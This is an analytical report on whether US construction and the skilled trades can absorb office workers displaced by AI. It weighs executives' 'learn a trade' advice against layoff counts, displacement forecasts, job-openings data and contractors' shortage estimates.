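# Can construction and the skilled trades absorb workers displaced by AI?

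## What does the advice to learn a trade promise?

The skilled trades are manual occupations that need long practical training, such as electrician, plumber, pipefitter, welder, carpenter and heating and cooling (HVAC) technician. As artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to do the work of programmers, call-centre agents and clerks, many executives, scientists and politicians have told people to learn a trade instead of counting on a desk job. Most of them are talking about the United States, where technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

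The advice to learn a trade makes two promises. The first is that trade work is safer from AI, so an electrician will stay employed longer than an analyst. The second is that the trades have room for displaced workers, meaning people who lose their jobs because AI now does the work. Advocates tend to argue for the first promise and assume the second.

### Who gives the advice

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, has repeatedly advised people to learn a trade. In 2025, he told British television that building data centres would take "hundreds of thousands" of electricians, plumbers and carpenters, and that the skilled crafts would have to keep "doubling and doubling and doubling every single year" (Fore, 2025). Taken literally, that would multiply the workforce by 32 in five years. In January 2026, he said that nobody needs a PhD in computer science to make a great living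 (Fortune, 2026). In May, he told electricians, plumbers and ironworkers that "this is your time" in a speech to Carnegie Mellon's graduating class (Fortune, 2026).

Jim Farley, who runs Ford, has said that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." (quoted in Lake, 2026, *‘Plumbers regularly earn more than lawyers’*). By September 2026 his forecast was more specific. He told reporters that AI would eliminate spreadsheet jobs in finance, call-centre jobs and entry-level programming, while tradespeople would use it as a "companion". *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a ‘companion’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the fullest account of his reasons. Also in September, Tim Chadwick, who leads Google's data-centre operations in Ohio and Indiana, wrote that hundreds of thousands of trade jobs were "just waiting to be filled". *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds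 of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) quotes him alongside Mary Barra of General Motors, who wants high-school students to hear that the trades are "maybe a little more AI-proof" than other careers.

All these executives need tradespeople, directly or indirectly. Ford employs more than 10,000 of them, Google builds and runs data centres, and Nvidia can sell its chips only as fast as builders put up data centres to hold them. Axios' *Google launches $50 million skilled worker initiative* (2026) reports that technology companies increasingly recognise that a lack of labour may hold up their expansion. Meta has pledged $115 million for an academy that will, Construction Dive reports, supply workers for its own projects. In *Growing the next generation of American workers*, Johnson (2026) announced, on behalf of Google's charitable arm, $50 million to help prepare more than 300,000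 people. That is about $170 per person, which can pay for better coursework and a mobile training centre but is far less than an apprenticeship costs. Farley has also joined Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, in a $2 billion initiative (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ford CEO Jim Farley teams with Jamie Dimon on $2 billion initiative*). In July 2026, Ford and Google founded an Alliance for America's Skilled Trades with the asset manager BlackRock and the workwear maker Carhartt. Ford's *Alliance for America's Skilled Trades Expands with New Companies* (2026) lists the firms that joined in September, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, and DeWalt and Milwaukee Tool, which sell tools to tradespeople.

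The executives may still be right despite this interest. A company that cannot find pipefitters knows about the shortage before any statistician does. But an employer gains from every extra trainee, including those whose arrival holds wages down, and has no particular reason to ask whether a former accountant ends up better off. The executives' testimony is good evidence that their own projects need workers now, but not that the trades could take in millions.

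Other advocates of the trades have no construction projects that need workers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize after pioneering the neural networks behind today's AI, expects machines to be slow to learn physical manipulation, so his tip for a safe career is "Train to be a plumber" (CP24, 2025). *If I was 18 now* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Albert Edwards, a Société Générale strategist known for his pessimism, said he would skip university and become an electrician if he were 18, though he was not giving the bank's view.

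Politicians have taken up the theme too. Axios' *Blue-collar revenge* reports that the Trump administration made a talking point of fast-rising blue-collar pay, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called jobs such as factory maintenance the future of the workforce. At an AI summit held by Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, the television host Mike Rowe said that children had been told for fifteen years to learn to code, but that AI now threatened coders and not welders.

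### The argument, step by step

Put in order, the reasoning is this:

1. AI takes over desk work first.
2. Physical work in varied places is much harder to automate.
3. The trades are already short of workers.
4. So people who lose desk jobs should move into the trades.

The case for step 1 is that desk work already reaches workers as text and numbers on a screen, and that once software can do a task, it can do it everywhere at once. Lake reports that the entrepreneur Daniel Priestley, speaking on a podcast, contrasted this with the Industrial Revolution, which took decades and needed a great deal of new infrastructure.

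Step 2 applies the same point in reverse. A plumber meets different pipes in every house, often behind a wall. Lichtenberg reports Farley's argument that electricians and mechanics must diagnose failures, apply practical judgement and work safely around complicated physical systems. Economists score occupations by their "exposure", roughly the extent to which AI can do or assist with their tasks. Brookings (2026) reviews these studies and finds that they agree in placing manual and craft work at the low end. The scores do not show whether AI will replace the workers in an exposed job or make them more productive. Brookings has since scored 148 occupations in construction, design and engineering to identify the "AI-durable" ones.

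Low exposure today, though, means that AI will affect the trades later than other work, not that they are permanently safe. Hinton himself expects AI to surpass people in most fields eventually, according to Digital Watch's *Plumbing still safe as AI replaces office jobs, says AI pioneer*. Leaders in the trades were conceding this by November 2026. In *Skilled trades leaders admit ‘nothing is future-proof’* (Fore, 2026), Ford and Carhartt executives maintain only that AI will assist manual workers and that employers will still need them.

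Step 3 rests on shortage estimates that differ widely in what they count. Even if step 3 is true, step 4 does not follow from the other three, because a job can be safe from AI and already taken. Hinton's remarks show this gap. He gave a separate reason for thinking health care safe, which is that demand for it is elastic, so doctors who were five times as efficient would supply five times as much care (Fortune, 2025). His argument for plumbing is that the work is hard for machines, which doesn't establish how many plumbers will be needed.

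### Advice for one person, policy for millions

Much of the advice was originally about young people, not displaced workers. Edwards was imagining himself at 18, Barra was talking about high-school students and Huang was addressing new graduates. The advice can be sound for a young person who likes practical work, has few bills and can find an apprenticeship. That person can treat the number of vacancies and the going wage as fixed, because one newcomer changes neither.

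A million newcomers would change both. As a policy, the advice depends on several assumptions that are missing from the four steps: that enough jobs would be left after the usual young entrants had taken theirs, that training programmes could expand, that mid-career office workers would want the work and be able to do it, that pay would hold up when they arrived, and that there would be equipment to install and power to connect.

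The young entrants are a substantial group. Lake reports that enrolment at vocationally focused community colleges rose by 16 per cent in 2023, before most of the current alarm about AI. The office workers in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) are leaving for teaching and health care as well as the trades.

In a Microsoft study of which jobs AI can do, the 40 most vulnerable occupations, nearly all office work, employed about 11 million Americans, according to Axios. The 40 least vulnerable, nearly all manual, employed about 5.5 million. If one in ten workers in the first group moved to the second, the second would have to grow by a fifth. Those 40 occupations are only part of manual work, so this comparison proves little about the trades in general, but it shows why learning a trade may be good advice for one person without being workable for a whole workforce.

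In Kiplinger's *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis*, Jennifer Schwab Wangers, president of a workforce training company, accepts that the shortage of tradespeople is real. But she argues that existing programmes, including the ones companies pay for, were built to fill vacancies and not to take in large numbers of displaced professionals. An entry-level HVAC technician in many areas earns $20 to $25 an hour, she writes, which is about $42,000 to $52,000 for a full year. That is a decent start for a school-leaver, but a large pay cut for someone fifteen years into a six-figure career with a mortgage to match.

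### What counts as a skilled trade

The size of the skilled trades depends on which occupations are counted. A study summarised in Contractor's *Skilled Trades Shortage Puts $325 Billion a Year in Economic Output* counts about 5.6 million US jobs in seven core trades. *Defining the Skilled Trades*, from the labour-market data firm Lightcast, counts 20 million. It includes 135 hands-on occupations that require no four-year degree but do require an apprenticeship, a certificate, some college or "other on-the-job training and experience", which is a broad criterion. The Alliance's list of 124 occupations is nearly as broad. *America's Skilled Trades Dashboard* shows that it includes printing press operators, jewellers, sailors and railroad conductors, which are probably not the jobs an office worker pictures when told that America needs skilled tradespeople.

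Construction employment counts people by their employer's industry, whatever their job. The government series *All Employees, Construction* (FRED, 2026) stood at 8.3 million in December 2025 as first published, almost unchanged from August. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) did not list construction among the industries that added jobs in October 2026. The 8.3 million includes craft workers and apprentices, but also labourers, helpers, supervisors, managers and payroll staff. It leaves out self-employed workers, including many plumbers.

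Construction work and the skilled trades overlap, but they are not the same. Some occupations are almost entirely within construction; O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry* shows that 97 per cent of roofers' helpers work in the industry. Ford's 10,000 skilled-trades workers, who repair robots and maintain assembly lines, work outside it. Many construction jobs are also not skilled trades. Labourers and helpers learn on the job and had median pay of $46,680 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It expects about 137,000 openings a year for them, nearly a quarter of the 587,000 yearly openings it projects for all construction and extraction occupations between 2025 and 2035. A forecast that construction will need workers therefore does not by itself mean that it will need electricians.

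### Stocks and flows

Some of the numbers in this debate are stocks and others are flows. A stock is a quantity at one moment, such as the number of people employed or the number of job openings, which are positions employers are trying to fill on a given day. A flow is a quantity over a period, such as the number of people hired in a year.

Suppose a town has 100 electricians' jobs. Over a year, five electricians retire, ten move from one local firm to another, and growth adds two jobs, so employers make 17 hires. If each post stays open for two months, about three are open on any given day. But the town has room for only seven newcomers, because the ten who changed firms each filled one vacancy and left another behind. The 17 hires, three vacancies and seven openings for newcomers all describe the same healthy labour market, but only the seven openings matter to a displaced bookkeeper,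 who must compete for them with the town's school-leavers.

The official projections count something close to the seven, adding growth to replacement demand, which is the hiring needed when people retire or leave an occupation. Their term for this total is "openings", which is easily confused with vacant jobs. The Alliance's figure of 1.7 million openings a year through 2035 is of this kind. If each took two months to fill, roughly 280,000 posts would be vacant on an average day, so Google's "hundreds of thousands" of open roles is about what one would expect even if employers filled every one without trouble.

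People constantly confuse the two. The Nevada Department of Veterans Services' *Skilled Trades Becoming New Go-To Careers* (2026) advertises to veterans 400,000 open trade jobs "today" and potentially 3.5 million more over eight years, as if both figures counted the same thing. The figure 2.1 million is also used in two ways. In Facilities Dive's summary of Lightcast's research, it is the number of openings that arise every year, most of which are filled. In *Critical skilled trades shortage threatens $1T in economic losses* (Steele, 2026), a release from the property firm JLL, it is the number of positions that could go unfilled by 2030. Fore puts the 2030 figure directly after Chadwick's open roles and calls them part of the same shortage.

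### Three tests

To absorb displaced workers, the trades would have to give them lasting jobs in sufficient number, soon enough, and without driving pay down sharply.

The advice promises **enough jobs** for displaced workers. Testing that means comparing the number of displaced workers who would enter the trades each year with the number of openings that year that the usual entrants would not have filled. Neither total employment in the trades nor a count of vacancies on one day shows how many such openings there are each year.

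The advice promises that a job will come soon enough. A household can live on savings and unemployment benefit for months, but a trade can take years to learn. A job that won't exist until 2032 is of limited use to someone laid off in 2026. Even after training, an electrician needs a site with equipment to wire.

**Tolerable pay.** Pay matters both to newcomers, who compare it with their old salaries, and to people already in the trade, whose wages the newcomers may lower. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median pay in May 2025 was $63,190 for electricians and $63,800 for plumbers and pipefitters, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. That is well short of the six figures in the headlines. Of the construction occupations the bureau lists, only lift installers have a median above $100,000.

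The trades would have to pass all three tests at once, because they could take in far more people if wages fell far enough or if everyone could wait ten years.

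## How many workers has AI displaced, and how many might it displace?

Whether the trades have enough jobs for displaced workers depends partly on how many workers AI displaces. By October 2026, US companies had blamed AI for about 208,000 layoffs in three and a half years, a tiny number in a country with 164 million workers. Some forecasts for the next decade exceed 2 million displaced workers a year. Neither number is a good guide to the other, because layoff counts leave out AI's effect on hiring, which seems to have been most of its effect so far.

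### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs reached the 208,000 figure by counting layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies announced and attributed to AI (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That averages about 5,000 a month. Roughly 5 million Americans leave or lose a job every month (Klein, *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*), so AI-attributed layoffs make up about one in a thousand of those departures.

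The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off staff find work, tallies the cuts that employers announce. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports the firm's AI-attributed total for the first seven months of 2026, which was more than double the 54,836 for all of 2025. The monthly figure peaked at 38,579 in May and fell to 1,265 in October. In November, employers blamed AI for 28 per cent of the 75,321 cuts they announced, or about 21,000 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) adds that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology firms, were now citing AI. AI can't have taken over work this unevenly, so the swings mostly reflect when a few large companies make announcements.

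There are good reasons to think the count is too high. Challenger records the reason an employer gives and does not check it. Klein suggests that technology companies may be cutting staff because they hired too many people, and citing AI because investors want to hear it. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that "the money for those roles" was being replaced even where the jobs themselves might not be. Workers cut only to free up money for AI still need new jobs, but AI has not taken over their work. The count also relies on announcements, which are only plans. Blumenfeld includes in the November report Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and with four years to do that, the company may be able to make some of the cuts without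 dismissals.

But Goldman's count may also be too low, because it leaves out firms that cut staff without announcing it or announce cuts without mentioning AI. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, surveyed 1,250 Americans in July and August 2026, and about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). If that share held for all American workers, 4.9 million people would have lost a job to AI, more than twenty times Goldman's count.

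That figure deserves little weight because three per cent of 1,250 is about 38 people, so a handful who misread the question or guessed wrongly about their employer's motives can change the result a great deal. Twice as many respondents said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. Still, the survey is a reason to treat 208,000 as a count of press statements, not a ceiling on the number of people affected.

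Goldman has also estimated the effect without relying on what companies say. Lichtenberg reports that, as of June 2026, Goldman's model put the net loss in the industries AI affects at about 11,000 jobs a month, or 132,000 a year. Because this is a net figure, it includes jobs that employers left unfilled as well as those they cut.

### What the national figures show

Unemployment among graduates is falling, when it should be rising if AI were displacing many office workers and they were struggling to find other jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the rate for people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree at 2.4 per cent in November 2026, down from 2.9 per cent a year earlier. The rate for the whole workforce fell from 4.5 per cent to 4.0 per cent over the same period.

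Unemployment fell, however, because the labour force shrank by about a million, and people who have stopped looking for a job do not count as unemployed. Slightly fewer people were in work than a year before. Employers are also adding few jobs, and payrolls fell by 6,000 in November.

Some industries look weaker than the total. Financial firms employed 129,000 fewer people in November than at their peak in May 2025. Much of their work is desk work that AI can do, so the decline could reflect early displacement, but it could also reflect a slump in lending. The bureau's figures don't separate the two causes. Goldman's economists see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August they described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking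 Human Jobs*).

### Young workers and the jobs they don't get

The most detailed evidence of an effect comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly data on millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age in each group from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group had fallen by 6 per cent, while employment of older workers in that group had grown by 6 to 9 per cent.

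That comparison alone could mislead if, for example, young programmers cluster in companies that were shrinking anyway because interest rates had risen. So the authors compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations still fell by about 16 per cent relative to those in the least exposed. They also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the AI and grew where they mostly use it for help with their own work.

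The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with data to June 2026, found that the gap had widened to 19 per cent. That means there were 19 per cent fewer young workers in exposed jobs than there would have been if their numbers had kept pace with those of workers the same age in less exposed jobs. The shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the paper found "no evidence of widespread, economy-wide job displacement".

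They call their results descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, part of it was opening before generative AI arrived, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a different dataset, the government's monthly household survey, and found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The study concentrated on June to August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Adding graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching, whom the official rate leaves out, raised the rate by nearly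 two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu cite four other recent studies that found sizeable declines in occupations exposed to AI and four that found little effect or other explanations.

Both results can be true. If a graduate fails to get a job as a junior analyst and works in a restaurant instead, the payroll data show one fewer worker in the exposed occupation, but the household survey counts the graduate as employed. Any harm would then appear as worse jobs before it appeared as unemployment.

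AI can also shrink an occupation without layoffs, by reducing hiring. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks, and 15% leave each year for other jobs or retirement. Normally it replaces them. If AI takes over part of the work and the insurer stops hiring, it has 85 clerks after a year and about 72 after two. It has no layoffs to announce, and no dismissed clerks claim unemployment benefits. The people affected are the 30 or so who would have been hired, and most of them will never know it. Cutting hiring is cheaper and less unpleasant than laying off existing staff, and Fairlie and Wu point to earlier research suggesting that firms may do it first.

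People who miss out in this way are not displaced workers, since they had no job to lose, but they would compete with displaced workers for apprenticeships. Many are in their early twenties, which makes them more likely candidates than a laid-off 50-year-old manager.

### Forecasts of displacement

The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The total depends on which jobs count as entry-level, but for every ten million of them, the loss would average a million a year. Turnover in junior posts is high, so employers could cut many of them as the insurer did, without dismissing anyone.

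Amodei sees new AI models before the public does. This gives him useful knowledge of their abilities, but it doesn't mean he can predict how quickly employers will reorganise around them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

Goldman Sachs assumes that AI will eventually raise output per worker by 15 per cent in rich countries. From this, its economist Joseph Briggs estimates that up to 9 per cent of workers could lose their jobs during the transition, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by a further 3 per cent. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the bank's estimate of job losses was 6 to 7 per cent in August 2025, within a range of 3 to 14 per cent. By June 2026 Briggs put it at 9 per cent, or 15 million American workers over a decade.

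If each worker produced 15 per cent more and the country wanted no more output than before, it would need 13 per cent fewer workers. Briggs's 9 and 3 per cent add up to nearly that, so the upper end of the forecast implies that customers would buy only a little more as prices fell, which would save few existing jobs. Many of the displaced workers could still find other jobs. In June, Briggs described the 15 million as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions".

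Fifteen million displaced workers over ten years would average 1.5 million a year, but Briggs does not expect an even spread. He found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and held steady while the economy grew. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Companies seem to put off disruptive changes in good times and make them when they have to cut costs. If half of the 15 million lost their jobs in two recession years, the average would be 3.75 million a year. The calm figures of 2026 are weak evidence against the forecast because the economy has not been in recession.

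### Why exposure is not job loss

Many of the alarming percentages in circulation come from exposure scores and are not forecasts of job losses. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, offer a recent example. They scored 236 occupations in finance, law, health care, sales and administration for exposure to AI agents, systems that carry out a whole piece of work by themselves. For each task in a job, they multiply four numbers between 0 and 1:

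- the task's importance in the job
- how well AI can do it
- how far AI can do it without handing over to a person
- how widely employers in the region will have adopted such systems

An occupation's score is the sum of its tasks' scores. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 93.2 per cent of the occupations pass the threshold for "moderate" risk by 2030.

This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the threshold is a score of 0.35 and high risk begins at 0.65. The occupations that Gupta and Kumar single out, including credit analysts and judges, score only 0.43 to 0.47. The scores also depend heavily on an assumed adoption figure. Their formula puts it at about 0.91 for San Francisco in 2030 and 0.69 for New York, so an occupation that scores 0.43 in San Francisco scores about 0.33 in New York and falls below the threshold, though the job is the same. The high ranking of judges is also odd,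 because courts will not dismiss them while the law requires a human to decide, even if software can draft much of a ruling.

Earlier estimates varied widely with the method. Frey and Osborne had experts rate whole occupations and estimated that 47 per cent of jobs were at high risk of automation. Later researchers looked at the separate tasks within each job and put the share at 9 to 14 per cent across rich countries.

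Even a perfect measure of exposure would not be enough to predict how many jobs will disappear. Suppose ten paralegals spend 40 per cent of their time drafting, and AI takes over all of it. Six people could now do the same amount of work. The law firm could dismiss four, let four leave without replacing them, or keep all ten and take on two-thirds more cases. Its choice depends largely on how many more clients it gets when legal work becomes cheaper. Klein recounts a similar change in accounting. The first electronic spreadsheet, released in 1979, did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days, and the number of accountants quadrupled over the next forty years.

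Gupta and Kumar reply that a spreadsheet took over calculation but left the accountant the rest of the job, whereas an agent may do the rest too. If one person can check the work of fifty bookkeeping agents, an employer has little reason to keep the bookkeepers for the remaining tasks. Demand for bookkeeping would have to grow enormously to save their jobs. The biggest uncertainty in all these forecasts is probably whether agents will become that reliable across ordinary office work, and the employment data cannot yet settle that question.

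### Three scenarios

Since no single forecast deserves much confidence, it makes more sense to test the trades against a range.

| Scenario | Workers displaced per year | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100,000 | Layoffs continue at roughly the pace of 2026, and AI affects employment mainly through hiring |
| Middle | 500,000 | AI displaces 3 per cent of workers over ten years, the bottom of Goldman's 2025 range |
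| High | 2 million | AI displaces about 12 per cent over ten years, between Goldman's latest estimate and the top of its 2025 range |

Only the low scenario fits the evidence so far. Its figure is a little below both Goldman's modelled loss of 132,000 jobs a year and the number of layoffs that companies blamed on AI in 2026. The scenario would hold in future only if AI changed office work much less than its developers expect, or if employers adjusted almost entirely by not replacing people who leave.

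Goldman's latest estimate, 1.5 million workers displaced a year, falls between the middle and high scenarios. In the high scenario, about 2 million people would lose their jobs every year. Displacement could also reach that rate for a year or two in a recession, even if the ten-year total turned out much smaller. Klein cites estimates that competition from China eliminated about 2 million US jobs in total, which was enough to devastate particular towns.

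All three scenarios count people who lose a job, even if they soon find another, and only some of them would want trade work or be able to do it. The scenarios leave out people whom employers never hire. If Goldman is right that slower hiring will reduce employment by 3 per cent, and that happens over ten years, including these people would add about 500,000 a year.

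## How many more workers do construction and the trades need?

Construction in the United States probably needs 350,000 to 450,000 newcomers a year, many of them to replace people who retire. The industry added only 124,000 jobs in the year to October 2026 and is officially projected to add about 41,000 a year over the next decade. Employers struggle to find electricians and some other trained workers, but the evidence for a general shortage of construction workers is much weaker.

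### The contractors' estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association with more than 23,000 members. In January 2026, ABC said the industry had to attract 349,000 "net new workers" that year and 456,000 in 2027. Construction Executive published the full announcement as *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026).

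Associated Builders and Contractors' *ABC 2026 Construction Industry Workforce Shortage Model* estimates how many new workers construction needs to keep labor supply and demand in balance. ABC forecasts how much construction spending will rise and allows about 3,450 new jobs for every extra $1 billion, a ratio based on past spending and employment. It then adds the number of workers it expects to retire. The model also uses current vacancies and unemployment, but it is proprietary, so outsiders can't see how much each part contributes.

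Anirban Basu, ABC's chief economist, said that retirement accounted for most of the need in 2026. That leaves fewer than 175,000 workers for growth, which implies at most $51 billion of extra spending at 3,450 workers per billion dollars. The need in 2027 is 107,000 workers higher. If nothing else in the model changed, another $31 billion of spending would produce that increase. Every $10 billion error in the spending forecast changes the estimate by 34,500 workers.

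The ratio has also fallen a lot. In 2021 ABC assumed at least 5,700 jobs per billion dollars, according to Building Safety Journal (2021). A later version described by Builder used 3,900, and by 2023 the ratio was 3,620. Rising prices may explain some of the decline, since a billion dollars buys less building work each year, but a fall of more than a third in two years suggests that ABC changed its method. With the 2021 ratio, the growth part of the 2026 estimate would be 65 per cent larger.

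ABC's total leaves out most of the ordinary movement of workers between construction and other industries. Associated Builders and Contractors' *ABC: 2024 Construction Workforce Shortage Tops Half a Million* (2024) projected that 1.9 million construction workers would leave for other industries that year and 2.1 million people would arrive from them. Many in both groups are probably people who take building work when it pays and leave when it doesn't. Still, construction can clearly take in many outsiders, at least in its most junior jobs. Associated Builders and Contractors' *Construction Workforce Shortage Tops Half a Million in 2023, Says ABC* (2023) reported that labourers, the most junior grade, had made up nearly four in ten new construction workers since 2012, while the number of carpenters had fallen.

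### Job openings

Construction employers had 259,000 job openings on the last day of October 2026, according to official data reported in *Construction's labor market turnover sped up in October* (Phillips, 2026). This count excludes jobs that contractors advertised and filled earlier in the month.

Those openings were 3 per cent of all construction jobs. The rate for the whole economy was 4.5 per cent a month earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings rate little changed at 4.5 percent in September 2026* (2026). At 4.5 per cent, construction would have had about 395,000 openings. Contractors often hire quickly and by word of mouth, so a low rate may be normal for them and doesn't rule out a shortage. But they are looking for fewer people than they used to. October's figure was about a third below the averages ABC itself reports for 2022 (more than 390,000 openings)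 and 2023 (377,000).

Openings in October were 32 per cent higher than a year before, but most of that increase was a recovery from a very low figure of about 196,000 in October 2025. The monthly numbers are also volatile, rising from 251,000 in August to roughly 310,000 in September before falling again.

One official figure does suggest that workers are scarce. Contractors laid off only 99,000 people in August, the fewest in any month since the series began in 2000. In Glass Magazine's *Construction Layoffs Fall to All-Time Low in August* (2026), Basu explains that housebuilding is weak but data centres are booming, so certain skilled workers are hard to find. A contractor who expects to need an electrician again in three months, and doubts they could hire one then, has good reason to keep the one they have.

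### What contractors report

The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), another trade association, surveyed the industry with the training body NCCER in July and August 2026. AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* found that 87 per cent of firms had openings for hourly craft workers. Of those firms, 88 per cent said the openings were at least as hard to fill as a year earlier.

Neither percentage measures how many workers are missing. A contractor with one vacancy counts towards the 87 per cent as much as a contractor with fifty. A quarter of firms had 11 or more unfilled craft positions. The 88 per cent combines the 50 per cent that found hiring harder with the 38 per cent that noticed no change. Even if nothing had changed since 2025, almost every firm that finds hiring difficult would still be in that group.

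The survey may also not be representative of contractors as a whole, because those with hiring problems may have been more likely than others to respond. About 1,830 unpaid respondents answered at least part of the questionnaire, and AGC gives no response rate.

In the survey, 37 per cent of firms had cut their staff by at least 5 per cent over the previous year, while 34 per cent had expanded theirs by at least 5 per cent. Among firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue, however, 79 per cent had expanded. Many small contractors are shrinking, but the workers a small housebuilder lets go are often not the ones a big contractor wants.

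The growing firms lack trained workers. Of the firms with openings for electricians, 81 per cent had difficulty filling them. The share was 77 per cent for HVAC technicians and roughly three-quarters for plumbers. Half of all respondents said that applicants lacked the skills, certificates or licences for the job, down from 57 per cent in 2025. A laid-off claims clerk lacks them too, and would need training to fill one of these jobs.

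Firms also lose many of the people they hire. Forty-two per cent reported recruits who never turned up or soon quit, and 83 per cent had lost at least some new field staff within 90 days. The most common reason firms gave was that the work was not what the recruits had expected. Some of the demand for new workers therefore comes from the need to replace recent recruits who quit.

### Official projections

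The longest-range projection is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August 2026, which covers the decade to 2035. The bureau expects construction employment to grow by 5.0 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for all employment. Its charts show that this growth amounts to 410,700 construction jobs, or about 41,000 a year. Over the same period, it expects office and administrative support occupations to lose 752,100 jobs. That loss is nearly twice the gain in construction, even though the projection assumes AI will change work no faster than earlier technologies did.

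In individual trades, most projected openings come from the need to replace workers who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians to rise by 9 per cent, or 75,900, between 2025 and 2035, which is about 7,600 new jobs a year. It projects 72,700 openings a year in total, so roughly 65,100 of them, or nine in ten, would be to replace electricians who retire or move to another occupation. The previous year's projections had 81,000 openings a year, so the outlook for newcomers has worsened slightly even as talk of an electrician shortage has increased.

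These numbers imply that 7 or 8 per cent of electricians leave the occupation every year. If a fifth are over 55 and all of them retire within ten years, retirement accounts for only about 2 percentage points of that. The other leavers change jobs, are promoted out of the trade or leave the labour force for other reasons.

Employment of plumbers and HVAC technicians is projected to grow more slowly. From 2024 to 2034, it is expected to rise by 8.1 per cent for HVAC technicians, according to Ma (2026), in *The U.S. construction industry's need for labor is soaring*, and by 4.5 per cent for plumbers, according to Columbia Gorge News. If both trades lose people at about the same rate as electricians, growth would account for roughly one in ten openings for HVAC technicians and one in twenty for plumbers.

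The bureau's projections cannot show that there will be a shortage, although people often cite its openings as evidence of one. The bureau assumes full employment in 2035, with as many workers as jobs apart from people who are briefly between jobs, and it says that it does not project an overall shortage or surplus. It also warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past, which is the situation in which large numbers of office workers would need new jobs.

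### Why the figures cannot be added together

Home builders separately put the need at 723,000 hires a year, counting both growth and the replacement of workers who leave. Ford's Jim Farley, whom Ma quotes, said in 2025 that construction was short nearly half a million workers. His figure is close to ABC's estimates and probably describes the same need.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
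| ABC's model | 349,000 in 2026 | Newcomers needed over a year for growth and to replace retirees |
| Official job openings | 259,000 on 31 October 2026 | Posts employers were trying to fill that day |
| Official projection, construction and extraction occupations | 587,000 a year to 2035 | Growth plus replacement of everyone who leaves the occupation |
| Official projection, construction industry | 41,000 a year to 2035 | Growth only |
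| Home builders | 723,000 a year | All hires, for growth and replacement |

These figures overlap, so an article that lists them all can make one vacancy look like five. Suppose an electrician retires and her employer is still advertising her job at the end of the month. ABC counts her among the retirements, and the government counts her job as an opening. The bureau's projection and the home builders' total both allow for her departure. If her employer answers AGC's survey, it is also among the 87 per cent of firms with openings.

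ABC's estimate is the most useful of these for judging how many displaced workers construction could take, because it tries to count newcomers to the industry and leaves out people who change employers within it. School-leavers and people from other industries already fill most of those places. Even if displaced office workers filled all 349,000, there would not be enough places for the 500,000 people who lose their jobs each year in the middle scenario.

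High gross figures are also normal in construction. The CCQ, the commission that oversees Quebec's construction industry, puts the industry's need at an average of 17,000 workers a year from 2026 to 2030 (*Vocational prospects 2026–2030*, 2026). Scaled up to the American population, that would be about 640,000 a year, close to the home builders' figure. A province of nine million people is unlikely to add 17,000 construction jobs every year, so most of those recruits must be replacing workers who leave.

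### Testing the shortage claim

Each January or February, ABC publishes one estimate for the current year and another for the next. It has done this for long enough that its earlier estimates can be compared with what happened.

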